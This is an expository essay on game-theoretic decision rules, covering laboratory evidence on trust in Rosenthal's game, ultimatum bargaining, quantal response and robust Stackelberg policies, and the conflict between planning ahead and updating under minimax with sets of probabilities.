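Beard and Beil had 35 pairs play the game for the dollar amounts in the opening table. *What drives failure to maximize payoffs in the lab* (Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn, 2011) reports that 66 per cent of the first movers took the safe 9.75. The other 12 relied on their partners. Ten of those partners picked r, and two gave up a quarter of a dollar to pick l. The first movers who relied on their partners therefore earned an average of 3 + 7 × 10/12, or about 8.83, almost a dollar less than the safe choice.

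Twelve decisions are a small sample. If second movers were just reliable enough for the first mover to break even, two or more of the 12 responses would still be bad about 7 per cent of the time.

Another treatment cut the safe payoff to 7, which lowered the break-even probability to 4/7, or 0.571. Only five of 25 first movers played safe. The other 20 relied on the second mover, who picked r every time. With a safe payoff of 9, 65 per cent of first movers played safe, though every second mover who got the chance again picked r.

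Beard and Beil wrote of the "near universality of maximizing play" among second movers, but that may not be enough to justify relying on them. Second movers faced the same choice whether the safe payoff was 9.75 or 7, so it makes sense to pool those two groups. Together they gave 30 good responses out of 32. At that rate, relying on the second mover in the original game has an expected payoff of 9.56, less than the safe 9.75. Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn put the rate across all of Beard and Beil's treatments at 97.8 per cent, which would raise the expected payoff to 9.85. But some of those treatments gave second movers much more to lose. The better policy depends on which second movers the first mover counts as similar, which can't be determined from the experiment.

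### The replications

In *Reliant Behavior in the United States and Japan*, Beard, Beil and Mataga (2001) repeated the experiment with Japanese participants, who played for yen. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt used American economics students and payoffs in cents. A bad response cost the second mover 60 cents in their first game and 2 cents in their second. Their third game multiplied the other payoffs by five but kept the cost at 2 cents.

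Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn had 30 first movers and 30 second movers in Paris play Beard and Beil's game ten times, with a new partner each time. In *Fluid Intelligence and Cognitive Reflection in a Strategic Environment*, Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016) used the same design with two other sets of payoffs. The second-to-last column of the table shows which first mover's choice would have earned more on average, given what the second movers did.

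| Experiment | Second mover's loss from l | Safe payoff | Break-even probability | Second movers who chose r | Average from relying | Better choice | First movers who played safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard and Beil, 35 pairs | 0.25 | 9.75 | 0.964 | 10 of 12 | 8.83 | Safe | 66% |
| Same, 25 pairs | 0.25 | 7 | 0.571 | 20 of 20 | 10 | Rely | 20% |
| Same, 32 pairs | 2 | 9.75 | 0.964 | 17 of 17 | 10 | Rely | 47% |
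| Beard and colleagues, 34 pairs | 50 | 1,450 | 0.952 | 6 of 7 | 1,350 | Safe | 79% |
| Same, 28 pairs | 50 | 1,050 | 0.571 | 9 of 14 | 1,125 | Rely | 50% |
| Goeree and Holt, 25 pairs | 60 | 80 | 0.857 | 21 of 21 | 90 | Rely | 16% |
| Same, 25 pairs | 2 | 80 | 0.857 | 9 of 12 | 72.5 | Safe | 52% |
| Same, 25 pairs | 2 | 400 | 0.857 | 4 of 5 | 380 | Safe | 80% |
| Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn, 300 decisions | 0.25 | 9.75 | 0.964 | 81% | 8.65 | Safe | 51% |
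| Hanaki and colleagues, 300 decisions | 0.25 | 8.50 | 0.571 | 81% | 9.35 | Rely | 27% |
| Same, 300 decisions | 1.50 | 9.75 | 0.964 | 92% | 9.44 | Safe | 55% |

(Published summaries disagree about some of the Japanese results. The table uses the figures that fit the number of pairs.)

The second mover always loses by choosing l, so the equilibrium rule recommends relying in all 11 rows and is right in five. Minimax recommends playing safe in all 11 and is right in six. Minimax regret does no better, because with two fixed choices it favours the safe one whenever the break-even probability is above one half. Economists chose these payoffs to make the game puzzling, so the tally is weak evidence of how often either rule would succeed elsewhere.

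The expected-value rule needs an estimate of reliability, but a rough one would have been good enough. A first mover who always assumed that four in five second movers would pick r would have made the better choice in nine of the 11 rows. Any estimate from 0.58 to 0.85 gives the same result. The two mistakes would have cost 25 cents and 10 cents. However, nobody had this figure before the experiments, and a first mover who began with an estimate of 0.98 would have relied on the second mover every time.

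Higher stakes didn't make first movers more willing to rely on the second mover. When Beard and Beil multiplied all the payoffs by six, 67 per cent of first movers played safe, almost the same share as before.

### Second movers nobody relied on

In Beard and Beil's experiments, the second mover acted only if the first mover relied on them. The experiments therefore did not show what the partners of cautious first movers would have done, or whether the caution was a mistake.

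Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn asked both players for a choice in every round. In the first round, only seven of the 30 first movers relied on their partners, and all seven partners picked r. An experimenter who saw only those seven would have concluded that second movers were perfectly reliable. But six of the other 23 second movers picked l, so 24 of the 30 picked r overall. At that rate, the expected payoff from relying was 8.60.

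The seven were a small sample, not a special group, since first movers knew nothing about their partners. Seven good responses in a row would happen about one time in six with this population. A drawback of the design is that second movers chose without knowing whether anyone was relying on them, so picking l often didn't lower their payoff. Someone who has just seen another person take a risk on them might be more careful.

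First movers relied on their partners 23 per cent of the time in the first round and 52 per cent afterwards, while second movers stayed about as reliable as they had been at the start. First movers averaged about 9.33 over the ten rounds, so they would have earned more by playing safe throughout.

Of the 30 second movers, 18 picked l between one and seven times and the other 12 picked r every time, so the individual records don't support blaming the bad responses on a few spiteful people. Envy doesn't seem to be the reason either. Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn ran a version in which both players get 10 if the first relies and the second picks r, so the second mover no longer gets half as much as the first. Second movers picked r in 73 per cent of rounds, which wasn't significantly different from the original 81 per cent.

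In two treatments, the first mover had information about their particular partner. In one, the second mover sent a message about their intentions, and in the other, the first mover saw all the partner's earlier choices. In both, about 89 per cent of the second movers whom someone relied on picked r, up from 84 per cent. This raised the value of relying to about 9.2, still less than the safe payoff.

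### How much of the caution is about the other person?

First movers may play safe for reasons unrelated to the second mover. Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty*, replaced the second mover with a computer and told first movers, in bold type, that it would always choose r. With the original payoffs, the share of decisions to rely on the second mover rose from 49 per cent with people to 77 per cent with the computer. Half of the first movers who faced the computer relied on it in all ten rounds, compared with a tenth of those who faced people.

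Doubt about the partner therefore explains much of the caution. But in 23 per cent of decisions, first movers took 9.75 when 10 was certain. In the two games where Hanaki and colleagues gave a reasoning test, high scorers relied on the computer more often than low scorers, but the scores didn't predict who would rely on a person.

First movers in these experiments also gave little weight to what the second mover stood to lose. When Hanaki and colleagues raised that loss from 0.25 to 1.50 euros, second movers picked r 92 per cent of the time instead of 81 per cent, but first movers relied on them no more. Goeree and Holt's students responded to a similar change, perhaps because the difference between 2 and 60 cents is harder to overlook.

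The choices of other first movers are poor evidence about second movers. A lender who sees rivals refusing a certain kind of borrower learns something about the rivals, but past repayment records are better evidence of whether those borrowers will repay.

### Threats that cost little to carry out

In Rosenthal's game, the second mover has no grievance, because both players gain if the first mover relies on the second and the second picks r. Goeree and Holt also tested a game closer to the monopolist's price war. The first mover can take a safe option or make a move that reduces the second mover's payoff. If the first mover makes that move, the second mover can accept the loss or give up more of its own payoff to punish the first mover.

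When punishment cost 40 cents, 88 per cent of first movers made the hostile move and nobody punished them. When it cost 2 cents, the first mover stayed safe in about a third of the 25 pairs, made the hostile move without being punished in another third, and made it and was punished in the rest. So about half of the second movers who faced a hostile move carried out a threat that is not credible under subgame perfection.

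The equilibrium argument gives the same answer in both cases, but a first mover who wants to know whether a threat is empty should ask how much carrying it out would cost the second mover. The monopolist in Rasmusen's example would lose 50 by fighting, half the market's revenue, and these results give an entrant no reason to fear that threat.

### Offers that people refuse

In the *ultimatum game*, the first mover proposes how to divide a sum of money and the second mover accepts or refuses. If the second mover refuses, neither gets anything. A second mover who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so under an equilibrium rule based on money alone, the first mover offers the smallest possible sum. As in the pricing problem, plain minimax doesn't help choose an offer, because any offer could be refused and the worst case is always 0. In practice, a cautious first mover makes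 an offer that almost nobody refuses.

The uncertainty here is about the second mover's preferences, since they know exactly what refusing will do. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, participants facing opponents who appeared as avatars accepted 25 per cent of offers of a tenth of the money and 99 per cent of equal splits. At those rates, a first mover who offers a tenth keeps 22.5 per cent of the money on average (0.25 × 90), while one who offers half keeps 49.5 per cent.

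An offer in between may do better than either. *Estimating risk aversion from Ultimatum Game data* (2004) describes how to find it. The method fits a curve to the observed refusals,

Pr(refuse an offer of x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(α + βx)),

and then finds the offer with the highest expected value for the first mover. As an illustration, the table below draws such a curve through the two acceptance rates above, which gives α = −2.52 and β = 0.142 when x is a percentage. Only the figures for offers of 10 and 50 per cent come from observed acceptance rates.

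| Offer | Chance of acceptance | First mover's average share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 58% | 46% |
| 33% | 90% | 60% |
| 40% | 96% | 58% |
| 50% | 99% | 49.5% |

The best offer on this curve is about a third. The first mover doesn't need to find it exactly, but offering ten points too little lowers the average share by about 8 points, while offering ten points too much lowers it by about 5. A first mover who isn't sure of the curve should therefore err on the side of offering more.

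The curve also depends on the circumstances. In the avatar study, people accepted more offers when the opponent had contributed more to the sum being divided. A first mover who applies a curve from one setting to another may therefore get the second mover's preferences wrong.

Goeree and Holt's bargaining experiment gives a case where assuming that players are self-interested predicts their behavior well. The first player proposes a division of 5 dollars. If the second player refuses, the sum shrinks to 2 dollars and the second player makes the final proposal. A self-interested first player would accept a penny at that stage, so the second player can expect almost 2 dollars by refusing. The first player should therefore demand 3 dollars. The average demand was 2.83 dollars, and 14 of 30 people demanded exactly 3 dollars.

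When the sum shrinks to 50 cents instead, the same reasoning implies a demand of 4.50. The average demand was 3.38, and 28 of 30 people asked for less than the theory predicts. People often refused the higher demands. The theory was accurate when the division it predicted was one that most people could tolerate, so a researcher who had run only the first version might have taken the result as evidence that people act out of self-interest.

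### An opponent who follows the larger prize

People can also be more predictable than equilibrium implies. Goeree and Holt had 25 pairs play a version of matching pennies in which neither player sees the other's choice. The column player represents the first mover here, and their payoff, in cents, comes first.

| | First mover plays Left | First mover plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Second mover plays Top | 40, 320 | 80, 40 |
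| Second mover plays Bottom | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |

In equilibrium, the second mover plays Top half the time, whether the highest payoff from Top is 320 or 80, because only even odds make the first mover indifferent. In the experiment, second movers split almost evenly when that payoff was 80, but 96 per cent played Top when it was 320, going after the large prize.

The first mover's best reply to Top is Right, and 84 per cent of first movers played it. Against the second movers' actual choices, a first mover who follows minimax and tosses a coin earns 60 cents on average. One who follows the equilibrium and plays Right seven-eighths of the time earns 73.8 cents. One who predicts that nearly everyone will go for the prize always plays Right and earns 78.4 cents. The equilibrium policy did fairly well, even though the equilibrium prediction about the second mover was badly wrong, because the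 policy happens to play the best reply most of the time.

### Putting a size on mistakes

The *quantal response* model, which researchers now often use for defence policies, gives a standard form to Rosenthal's idea that people choose better when more depends on the choice:

Pr(b | a) = exp(λu₂(a, b)) ÷ sum over all responses b′ of exp(λu₂(a, b′)).

λ measures the second mover's accuracy. When λ is 0, they pick at random, and as λ grows, they get closer to always giving the best response. As in Rosenthal's formula, only differences in payoff matter, and λ depends on the units of payoff.

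The model of the second mover can change the best commitment considerably. In Conitzer's game, if the first mover plays U with probability x, right is better than left for the second mover by 1 − 2x. The first mover's payoff is x + 2 × Pr(right), so the standard advice is to set x just below one half, where the second mover still prefers right. The table compares this advice with the best policy for each level of accuracy and with the minimax policy, which always plays U.

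| Accuracy λ | Payoff at x = 0.49 | Best x | Payoff at best x | Payoff from minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.49 | Just below 0.5 | Nearly 2.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.69 | 0.39 | 2.37 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 0.21 | 2.11 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

At x = 0.49 the second mover gains only 0.02 by choosing right over left, so even a fairly accurate one often picks left. The first mover does better by giving up some of its own payoff to make right clearly more attractive. The minimax policy becomes best only when the second mover chooses almost at random, because the first mover can then do little to influence the response.

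A first mover who uses this model has to estimate λ, and experiments on Rosenthal's game suggest that an estimate from one game may not hold in another. In Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn's data, second movers picked r 81 per cent of the time when l cost them 0.25, which implies a λ of about 5.7 per euro. When Hanaki and colleagues raised the cost to 1.50, second movers picked l one time in 12 or 13, whereas that λ predicts about one in 5,000. A first mover who trusted the prediction would have relied on the second mover and earned 9.44 on average instead of 9.75.

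Some second movers evidently respond badly even when the mistake costs them a lot. Someone who has misread the instructions, for example, makes the same mistake whether it costs 25 cents or 10 dollars. The first mover could add a fixed share of such people to the model. When the break-even probability is as high as 0.964, that share matters more than λ.

### Policies that tolerate near-best responses

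Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, take a different approach that requires no error probabilities. The first mover chooses an amount δ and assumes that the second mover might pick any response that falls short of its best by less than δ. Among those responses, the first mover prepares for the worst:

choose a to maximise the minimum of u₁(a, b), over every b with u₂(a, b) > (second mover's best payoff against a) − δ.

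This rule lies between two already discussed. If δ is tiny, the first mover prepares for a second mover who responds almost perfectly. If δ is larger than anything the second mover could lose, the first mover prepares for every response, and the rule becomes minimax. The rule is the same whether the second mover miscalculates, misjudges the policy, or has slightly different payoffs from those the first mover assumed.

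In Conitzer's game, the first mover can rule out left by making right better for the second mover by at least δ. This requires 1 − 2x ≥ δ, so the highest safe value of x is (1 − δ)/2, which guarantees the first mover an expected payoff of 2.5 − δ/2.

| Allowed error δ | Policy: probability of U | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Above 1 | 1 | 1 |

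The first mover loses little by protecting against small errors. With δ at 0.1, it gives up 0.05 of the ideal 2.5. The ordinary commitment policy, at one half, would guarantee only 0.5 against the same second mover, and minimax would guarantee 1.

The guarantee drops suddenly once δ passes 1, because no policy makes right better than left by more than 1. Gan and colleagues define the *inducibility gap*, Δ, as the largest margin by which the first mover can make any response it chooses the second mover's best. In this game Δ is 1. They prove that if both players' payoffs run from 0 to 1 and δ is below Δ, the first mover loses at most δ/Δ compared with the ideal commitment payoff. A small increase in δ can cause a sudden drop in the guarantee only when δ is at or above Δ.

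The proof builds such a policy by mixing two others. The first is the ideal commitment policy, under which the desired response is at least tied for best. The second, which gets weight δ/Δ, makes that response best by Δ. Under the mixture, the desired response is best by at least δ, so no other response counts, and the first mover still follows the ideal policy with probability 1 − δ/Δ. In Conitzer's game, the ideal policy plays U half the time and the second policy always plays D, so the mixture plays U with probability (1 − δ)/2, as in the table.

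The bound doesn't hold when Δ is 0, as in Guo and colleagues' patrol game, where even tiny errors can keep the defender from getting the promised payoff of 50.

The strict inequality in the definition ensures that a best policy always exists. Gan and colleagues note that Pita and colleagues had used a close variant that also counts responses falling short by exactly δ. Under that variant, some games have no best policy, as with the weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

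Finding that policy can be slow. Gan and colleagues give a method that checks every set of near-best responses, and the number of sets doubles with each response added to the second mover's options. They also prove that even approximating the policy closely is NP-hard in general. This isn't a problem when the second mover has only a few responses, as in all the games above.

Prediction is harder with several second movers, because they also respond to one another and there may be more than one equilibrium they could settle into. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) studies a first mover who guards against this uncertainty. It uses approximate rather than exact equilibria among the second movers.

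Choosing δ is difficult. In Rosenthal's game, a bad response costs the second mover 0.25. A first mover who sets δ at 0.25 or less relies on the second mover, and one who sets it any higher plays safe. Allowing for errors of up to half a dollar leads to the better choice in Beard and Beil's original game. But it also leads the first mover to play safe when the safe payoff is only 7, even though every second mover in that case picked r and relying earned 10. This happens because the first mover treats l as if it were certain once it counts as a possible response, however rare it is.

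Gan and colleagues' policy therefore works best when a small concession removes the bad response, as in Conitzer's game. In Rosenthal's game, the first mover has no such concession, so they have to estimate how often second movers pick l.

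## Whether the policy is judged before or after information arrives

A first mover who has to estimate how often second movers pick l may learn something about a particular second mover before acting. Suppose that in Rosenthal's game the second mover can first promise to pick r. Four in five make the promise, and 98 per cent of them keep it. Of those who make no promise, 83 per cent pick r anyway. The expected payoff from relying is then 3 + 7 × 0.98 = 9.86 after a promise and 3 + 7 × 0.83 = 8.81 without one. Playing safe earns 9.75 in both cases, so a first mover who maximises expected payoff relies only after a promise. This policy earns 9.84 on average, compared with 9.65 for always relying.

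It makes no difference whether the first mover writes this rule down in advance or waits for the message and then decides. If x stands for the information that arrives,

expected payoff of a policy = sum over x of Pr(x) × (expected payoff given x).

The first mover's choice after a given message affects only that message's term in the expected-value sum, so the best plan makes each term as large as possible. Someone who reads the message, updates by Bayes's rule and then chooses does the same. Messages with probability 0 add nothing to the sum, so the argument doesn't restrict what a plan prescribes for them.

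The formula takes the second mover's behaviour as given. A first mover who commits to a plan in order to influence that behaviour, as in Conitzer's game, may later want to abandon it. A minimax first mover can want to abandon a plan even without such influence, because the worst case can change once a message arrives. The worst case for the whole plan is the single opponent, or single set of facts, that does the most damage across all the messages together, while the worst case after one message is whichever does the most damage given that message.

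### A doubt about games played in stages

Game theorists often analyse a game played in stages by listing each player's complete strategies in a table and finding the minimax strategies. According to *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, the usual conclusion is that in a zero-sum game, players who remember their own moves do well to follow these strategies throughout. Aumann and Maschler offered examples that they thought cast doubt on this conclusion.

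Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, restated their argument with a small poker game. A bettor gets a high or a low card with equal probability, and the caller can't see it. The bettor can drop out, in which case nobody pays anything, or raise by 1 or 2. The caller then drops or calls. The caller is the first mover because they settle on a policy before the bettor acts, though they carry it out afterwards. The table shows what the caller loses.

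| | Caller drops | Caller calls, card is high | Caller calls, card is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor raises by 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Bettor raises by 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The bettor's best strategy is to raise by 2 with every high card and with two-thirds of low cards, and never to raise by 1. When the bettor raises by 2, the caller's minimax policy is to drop with probability 2/3 and call with probability 1/3.

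Against the bettor's best strategy, three-fifths of these raises come from high cards. Calling then costs 3/5 × 3 − 2/5 × 2 = 1 on average, the same as dropping, so the planned response also costs 1 and no other response would cost less. But if the bettor had raised only with a high card, the planned response would cost 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 5/3. Dropping always costs 1, so a caller who sees the raise and wants the best guarantee from that point on should drop.

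From the start of the game, the comparison comes out differently.

| Caller's response to a raise of 2 | Average loss if bettor raises only with high cards | Average loss if bettor raises with every card |
|---|---|---|
| Always drop | 1/2 | 1 |
| Planned mixture | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Always call | 3/2 | 1/2 |

A bettor who raises only with high cards wins 5/3 against the planned response half the time, and nothing when the card is low. A caller who follows the plan therefore never loses more than 5/6 on average. Always dropping could lose the caller 1 on every deal, because the bettor could raise with any card.

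Davis's 1974 reply, *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, stated that Aumann and Maschler had questioned matters long considered settled. The 5/6 is a good reason to keep the settled view if the caller can choose a policy in advance and stick to it, but a weaker one if the caller can reconsider after the raise.

Ponssard concluded that as play goes on, an optimal plan remains a best response to the other side's optimal strategy at every point reached with positive probability, but may no longer give the best guarantee. Ponssard expected both properties to hold at every point only in games where players see all earlier moves.

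### Replying to a mistake

Equilibrium reasoning also has a problem when the bettor raises by 1, which the best strategy never includes. To keep the average loss at 5/6, the caller must plan to call this raise between half and two-thirds of the time. If the caller called more often, a bettor with a high card could collect more than 5/3, and if less often, a bettor with a low card could profit.

This mixture is a best response only if the chance of a high card after the raise is exactly 2/3. That would require bettors to make the mistake twice as often with high cards as with low ones. The caller has no reason to believe this, since they know only that the bettor has made a mistake. Ponssard asked whether a mistake could be "optimal".

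The mixture might instead be a threat that keeps the bettor from raising by 1. Ponssard (1974), in *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form*, found this explanation unconvincing because threats should play no part in a zero-sum game and the model should already include any power to commit.

*E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974), a revised version of the paper, sets out the caller's dilemma. The caller can either follow the plan, acting as if bettors make mistakes in one specific way, or form an opinion about the mistake. For example, if only timid bettors with low cards raise by 1, the caller should always call and win 1. But a bettor who foresaw this would raise by 1 with a high card and collect 2 instead of 5/3. The raise would then no longer be a mistake, and the caller's average loss could rise from 5/6 to 1.

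Harsanyi suggested choosing the caller's reply by supposing that the bettor has to make each raise with at least some tiny probability. As that probability shrinks, the caller's best reply to a raise of 1 approaches calling five times in nine. Raising 1 by mistake then costs the bettor 1/9 whichever card they hold. But the answer depends on how the modeller introduces the mistakes. Ponssard compared three ways in a version of the game with one high card in three, and the caller called 67, 53 and 56 per cent of the time.

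### Opponents who know different things

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explained the conflict between planning and updating in terms of what Wald's imaginary opponent knows. In a version of their main example, a first mover guesses whether a second mover will cooperate, and loses 1 if the guess is wrong. Two-thirds of second movers cooperate. Before guessing, the first mover sees whether the second mover is wearing a red or blue coat, but does not know how coat color relates to cooperation.

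A first mover who plans ahead decides to guess "cooperate" whatever coat the second mover wears. This guess is wrong one time in three, however coats and cooperation are related. But once the first mover sees a red coat, the probability that the second mover cooperates could be anything from 0 to 1, so the minimax guess is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. The same happens if the coat is blue. The first mover therefore knows beforehand that seeing either coat will make them abandon the plan and raise their expected loss from 1/3 to 1/2, so they would do better not to look.

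Grünwald and Halpern describe two games against a bookie who wants the first mover to lose. In one, the bookie chooses a population before anyone sees the coat. The bookie can put all the people who refuse in red, but then everyone in blue cooperates, so guessing "cooperate" is still wrong only a third of the time. In the other, the bookie sees the coat first and then chooses a population in which everyone wearing that colour refuses. Guessing "cooperate" would now be wrong every time, and tossing a coin is the best defence. Each recommendation is the first mover's equilibrium strategy in its own game, so Grünwald and Halpern see no real inconsistency.

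The same explanation applies to the poker game. The figure of 5/3 comes from assuming that the bettor chooses when to raise after learning that a raise has happened. Such a bettor bears no loss from throwing away low cards. An expected-value first mover avoids the problem because there is only one probability distribution, so the bookie has nothing to choose and the two games are the same.

In the coat example, a minimax planner can ignore information whose meaning is unclear, but this doesn't work in general. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks door 1 out of three, and a host who knows where the car is opens another door to show a goat. The contestant can then stay or switch, but doesn't know how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats. Suppose the loss from missing the car is 1, or 1.1 if the contestant switched.

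The best plan is to always switch, which loses 0.37 on average. A contestant who ignores the host has no reason to risk the extra charge, so they stay with door 1 and lose 0.67 on average. A contestant who updates and then applies minimax allows the chance that the car is behind door 1 to be anything from 0 to 1/2. They switch 48 per cent of the time and lose 0.52 on average.

### Restoring consistency, and what it costs

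The bookie gains from waiting by exploiting combinations that the first mover has ruled out. In the coat example, everyone in red refuses in one possible population and everyone in blue refuses in another, but no possible population has both. A set of probability distributions is *rectangular* if it contains every distribution formed by taking the chances of the messages from one member and the chances of what follows each message from any member, possibly a different one for each message.

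Epstein and Schneider (2002) showed in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that people who maximise expected utility at every stage are consistent over time if and only if they update by Bayes's rule. People who judge policies by the worst case over a set of distributions must update each distribution by Bayes's rule and also use a rectangular set. Grünwald and Halpern proved that if the set is rectangular, every policy that is minimax after the information arrives is also minimax beforehand.

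A first mover can make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but some of these may contradict what the first mover knows. In the coat example, the additions include a population in which nobody cooperates, and the enlarged set contains every possible distribution. The first mover now plans to toss a coin and still does so after seeing the coat. The plan and the later choice agree, but only because the first mover ignores the fact that two-thirds of people cooperate.

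Epstein and Schneider illustrate the drawback with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The share of blue balls in the urn could be anything from 1/6 to 1/2. Someone draws a ball and first announces only whether it is green. One bet wins if the ball is red or green, and the other wins if it is blue or green. The table gives the lowest probability of winning each bet.

| | Red or green | Blue or green |
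|---|---|---|
| Original set, before the announcement | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Original set, after "not green" | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Enlarged set, before the announcement | 1/2 | 4/9 |

Before the announcement, a cautious bettor prefers betting on "blue or green" to betting on "red or green", because "blue or green" has a known 2/3 chance of winning. If the ball isn't green, the same bettor prefers red to blue, and if it is green, both bets win. The announcement therefore leaves the bettor either regretting the choice or indifferent to it. Enlarging the set of probabilities removes the conflict by reversing the first preference. The enlarged set combines the highest chance that the ball isn't green, 5/6, with the highest chance of red among the balls that aren't green, 2/3, so it includes a 5/9 probability of red, although the bettor knows that a third of the balls are red.

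Epstein and Schneider reply that the enlarged set describes how someone who reasons backwards from the end makes decisions, and needn't match what that person thinks is in the urn. They accept that consistency is hard to defend in the urn example, but think it is natural in many others. If, for instance, the chance of a good response lies between 0.96 and 0.99 each year, and last year's chance reveals nothing about this year's, the set is rectangular from the start. It wouldn't be if the chance were unknown but the same every year, because each year's responses would be evidence about the next.

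Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which news arrives. If the announcement in the urn example were about red instead of green, the original set would already be rectangular. A first mover who controls what the later decision-maker hears can sometimes avoid the conflict by changing the announcement.

Another option is to keep the original set and stick to the plan, which means giving up *consequentialism*, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The caller in Ponssard's game gives it up when they call a raise partly because of what a bettor with a low card would otherwise have gained. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021) presents a choice between relaxing consistency and relaxing consequentialism once people care about unknown probabilities. Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2019) change the updating rule instead. They study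 games in which players dislike unknown probabilities and show that strategies can be optimal at every point if players update by a generalised form of Bayes's rule.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict arises from a mistake in how theorists define consistency. Hill says a plan should be judged against the events the decision-maker envisages and plans for, not a list fixed by the theorist. This helps someone who never thought about coats, but a first mover who expects to see a coat and has planned for it still has to decide what to do when it appears.

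### Choosing a treatment from imperfect evidence

Governments face the same problem when they decide whether to introduce a treatment that was tested on a different population. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) compares a minimax regret rule chosen before the data arrive with one chosen afterwards.

Suppose the average effect in the experimental population is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the effect in the target population may differ from it by up to 2. The government sees only an estimate of the experimental effect. The estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right 84 per cent of the time.

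If the experimental effect is 1, the effect in the target population lies between −1 and 3. A government that treats a share a of the population has a regret of 3(1 − a) if the true effect is 3, because it treated too few people, and a regret of a if the true effect is −1. The two regrets are equal at a = 3/4.

Under the after-the-data rule, the government treats 75 per cent of people if the estimate is positive and 25 per cent if it is negative. Under the before-the-data rule, the imaginary opponent must fix the true effect before the estimate exists, so all that matters is the average share treated across the possible estimates. The government wants this average to be 75 per cent when the experimental effect is 1. Because some estimates will have the wrong sign, it can get there by treating 87 per cent after a positive estimate and 13 per cent after a negative one. (Other rules with the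 same averages are equally good.)

With a standard deviation of 2, the estimate has the right sign only 69 per cent of the time. Even the rule of treating everyone after a positive estimate and nobody after a negative one falls short of the 75 per cent average, so it becomes the before-the-data rule. The after-the-data rule doesn't change.

| Standard deviation of the error | Share treated after a positive estimate, before-the-data rule | Same, after-the-data rule | Largest expected regret, before-the-data rule | Same, after-the-data rule |
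|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 0.93 | 1.21 |

The regrets in the table are averages over the possible estimates, so the before-the-data rule is bound to look better. After a very large positive estimate, treating 87 per cent could bring a regret of 0.87, against 0.75 for treating 75 per cent. But under the after-the-data rule, the government never treats more than 75 per cent, however large the estimate, so Aradillas Fernández and colleagues note that the rule's regret doesn't vanish even when the experimental effect is enormous.

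The government could treat everyone with probability 3/4 and nobody otherwise, instead of treating three-quarters of the population, and the calculation would be the same. As in the pricing problem, randomising helps only if the imaginary opponent moves before the draw. Suppose the government is sure that the experimental effect is 1. If the opponent can wait for the draw, treating everyone risks a regret of 1 and treating nobody risks 3. Giving some probability to treating nobody can't help, so the government should treat everyone.

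The two rules can still differ when randomisation is ruled out. If the policy is judged after the data arrive, the best fixed rule is to treat everyone if the estimate is above 0. If it is judged before the data arrive, and the standard deviation is 1, the best cut-off is either 0.33 or −0.33. The practical difference is slight, since the largest expected regret is about 0.83 with either of these cut-offs and 0.84 with a cut-off of 0. With a standard deviation of 2, the best cut-off is 0 under both approaches.

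### When to bind whoever acts later

A first mover who maximizes expected value can leave the decision to a later decision-maker who has the same aims and probabilities. This does as well as the best rule and avoids having to write instructions for every possible message. But the first mover has a reason to bind the later decision-maker if the rule will influence the second mover, as in Conitzer's game, or if the later decision-maker wants something different, as Frankel's teacher might.

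For a minimax first mover, it matters who else learns the information. Suppose a bank faces the payoffs in Rosenthal's game and knows that 97 per cent of its borrowers repay. This is just above the break-even probability, so its rule is to lend. A branch manager also sees whether each applicant lives north or south of the river, but the bank has no repayment records by district. If the manager updates on an applicant's district and then applies minimax, northerners are refused because the north might have very few borrowers, all of whom default. The same reasoning applies to southerners, so the branch lends to nobody. Borrowers' habits don't depend on which address the manager has read, so the bank should bind the manager to its original rule.

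The advice changes if a dishonest broker can find out which district the manager is considering and send applicants from there who won't repay. The bank's 97 per cent is based on past borrowers, so the bank can't rely on it against someone who acts on the same information as the manager. In that case, the bank should let the manager refuse.

The first mover can also allow discretion within limits. The caller's plan in Ponssard's game limits a bettor with a high card to 5/3 and one with a low card to 0. The caller can answer an unexpected raise in any way that respects both limits without weakening the overall guarantee. Calling five times in nine leaves the largest margin. Programs that play games with hidden information use a similar safeguard. *Game of Thought* (2026), which applies game theory to how language models ask questions, explains that the best play in a later part of such a game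 can depend on branches that play never reached. A program therefore can't solve the later part in isolation, and a safe method revises the original plan only in ways guaranteed to do no worse.

Randomised policies need stronger enforcement than fixed ones. Bade (2016) describes people who carry out any fixed plan that was optimal at the start but not every randomised one, because seeing the result of the draw doesn't change their preferences. Suppose a government gets a positive estimate and draws "treat nobody". Treating nobody risks a larger regret than treating everyone, so its officials will want to draw again. Redrawing would change the odds that made the policy optimal, so the first mover has to make the draw final.

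Discretion is most useful for events that the first mover never considered. The bank based its rule on a record of ordinary borrowers. If a flood closes half the businesses in the north, the bank has no plan for that, so the manager should be free to use what they know about the flood.
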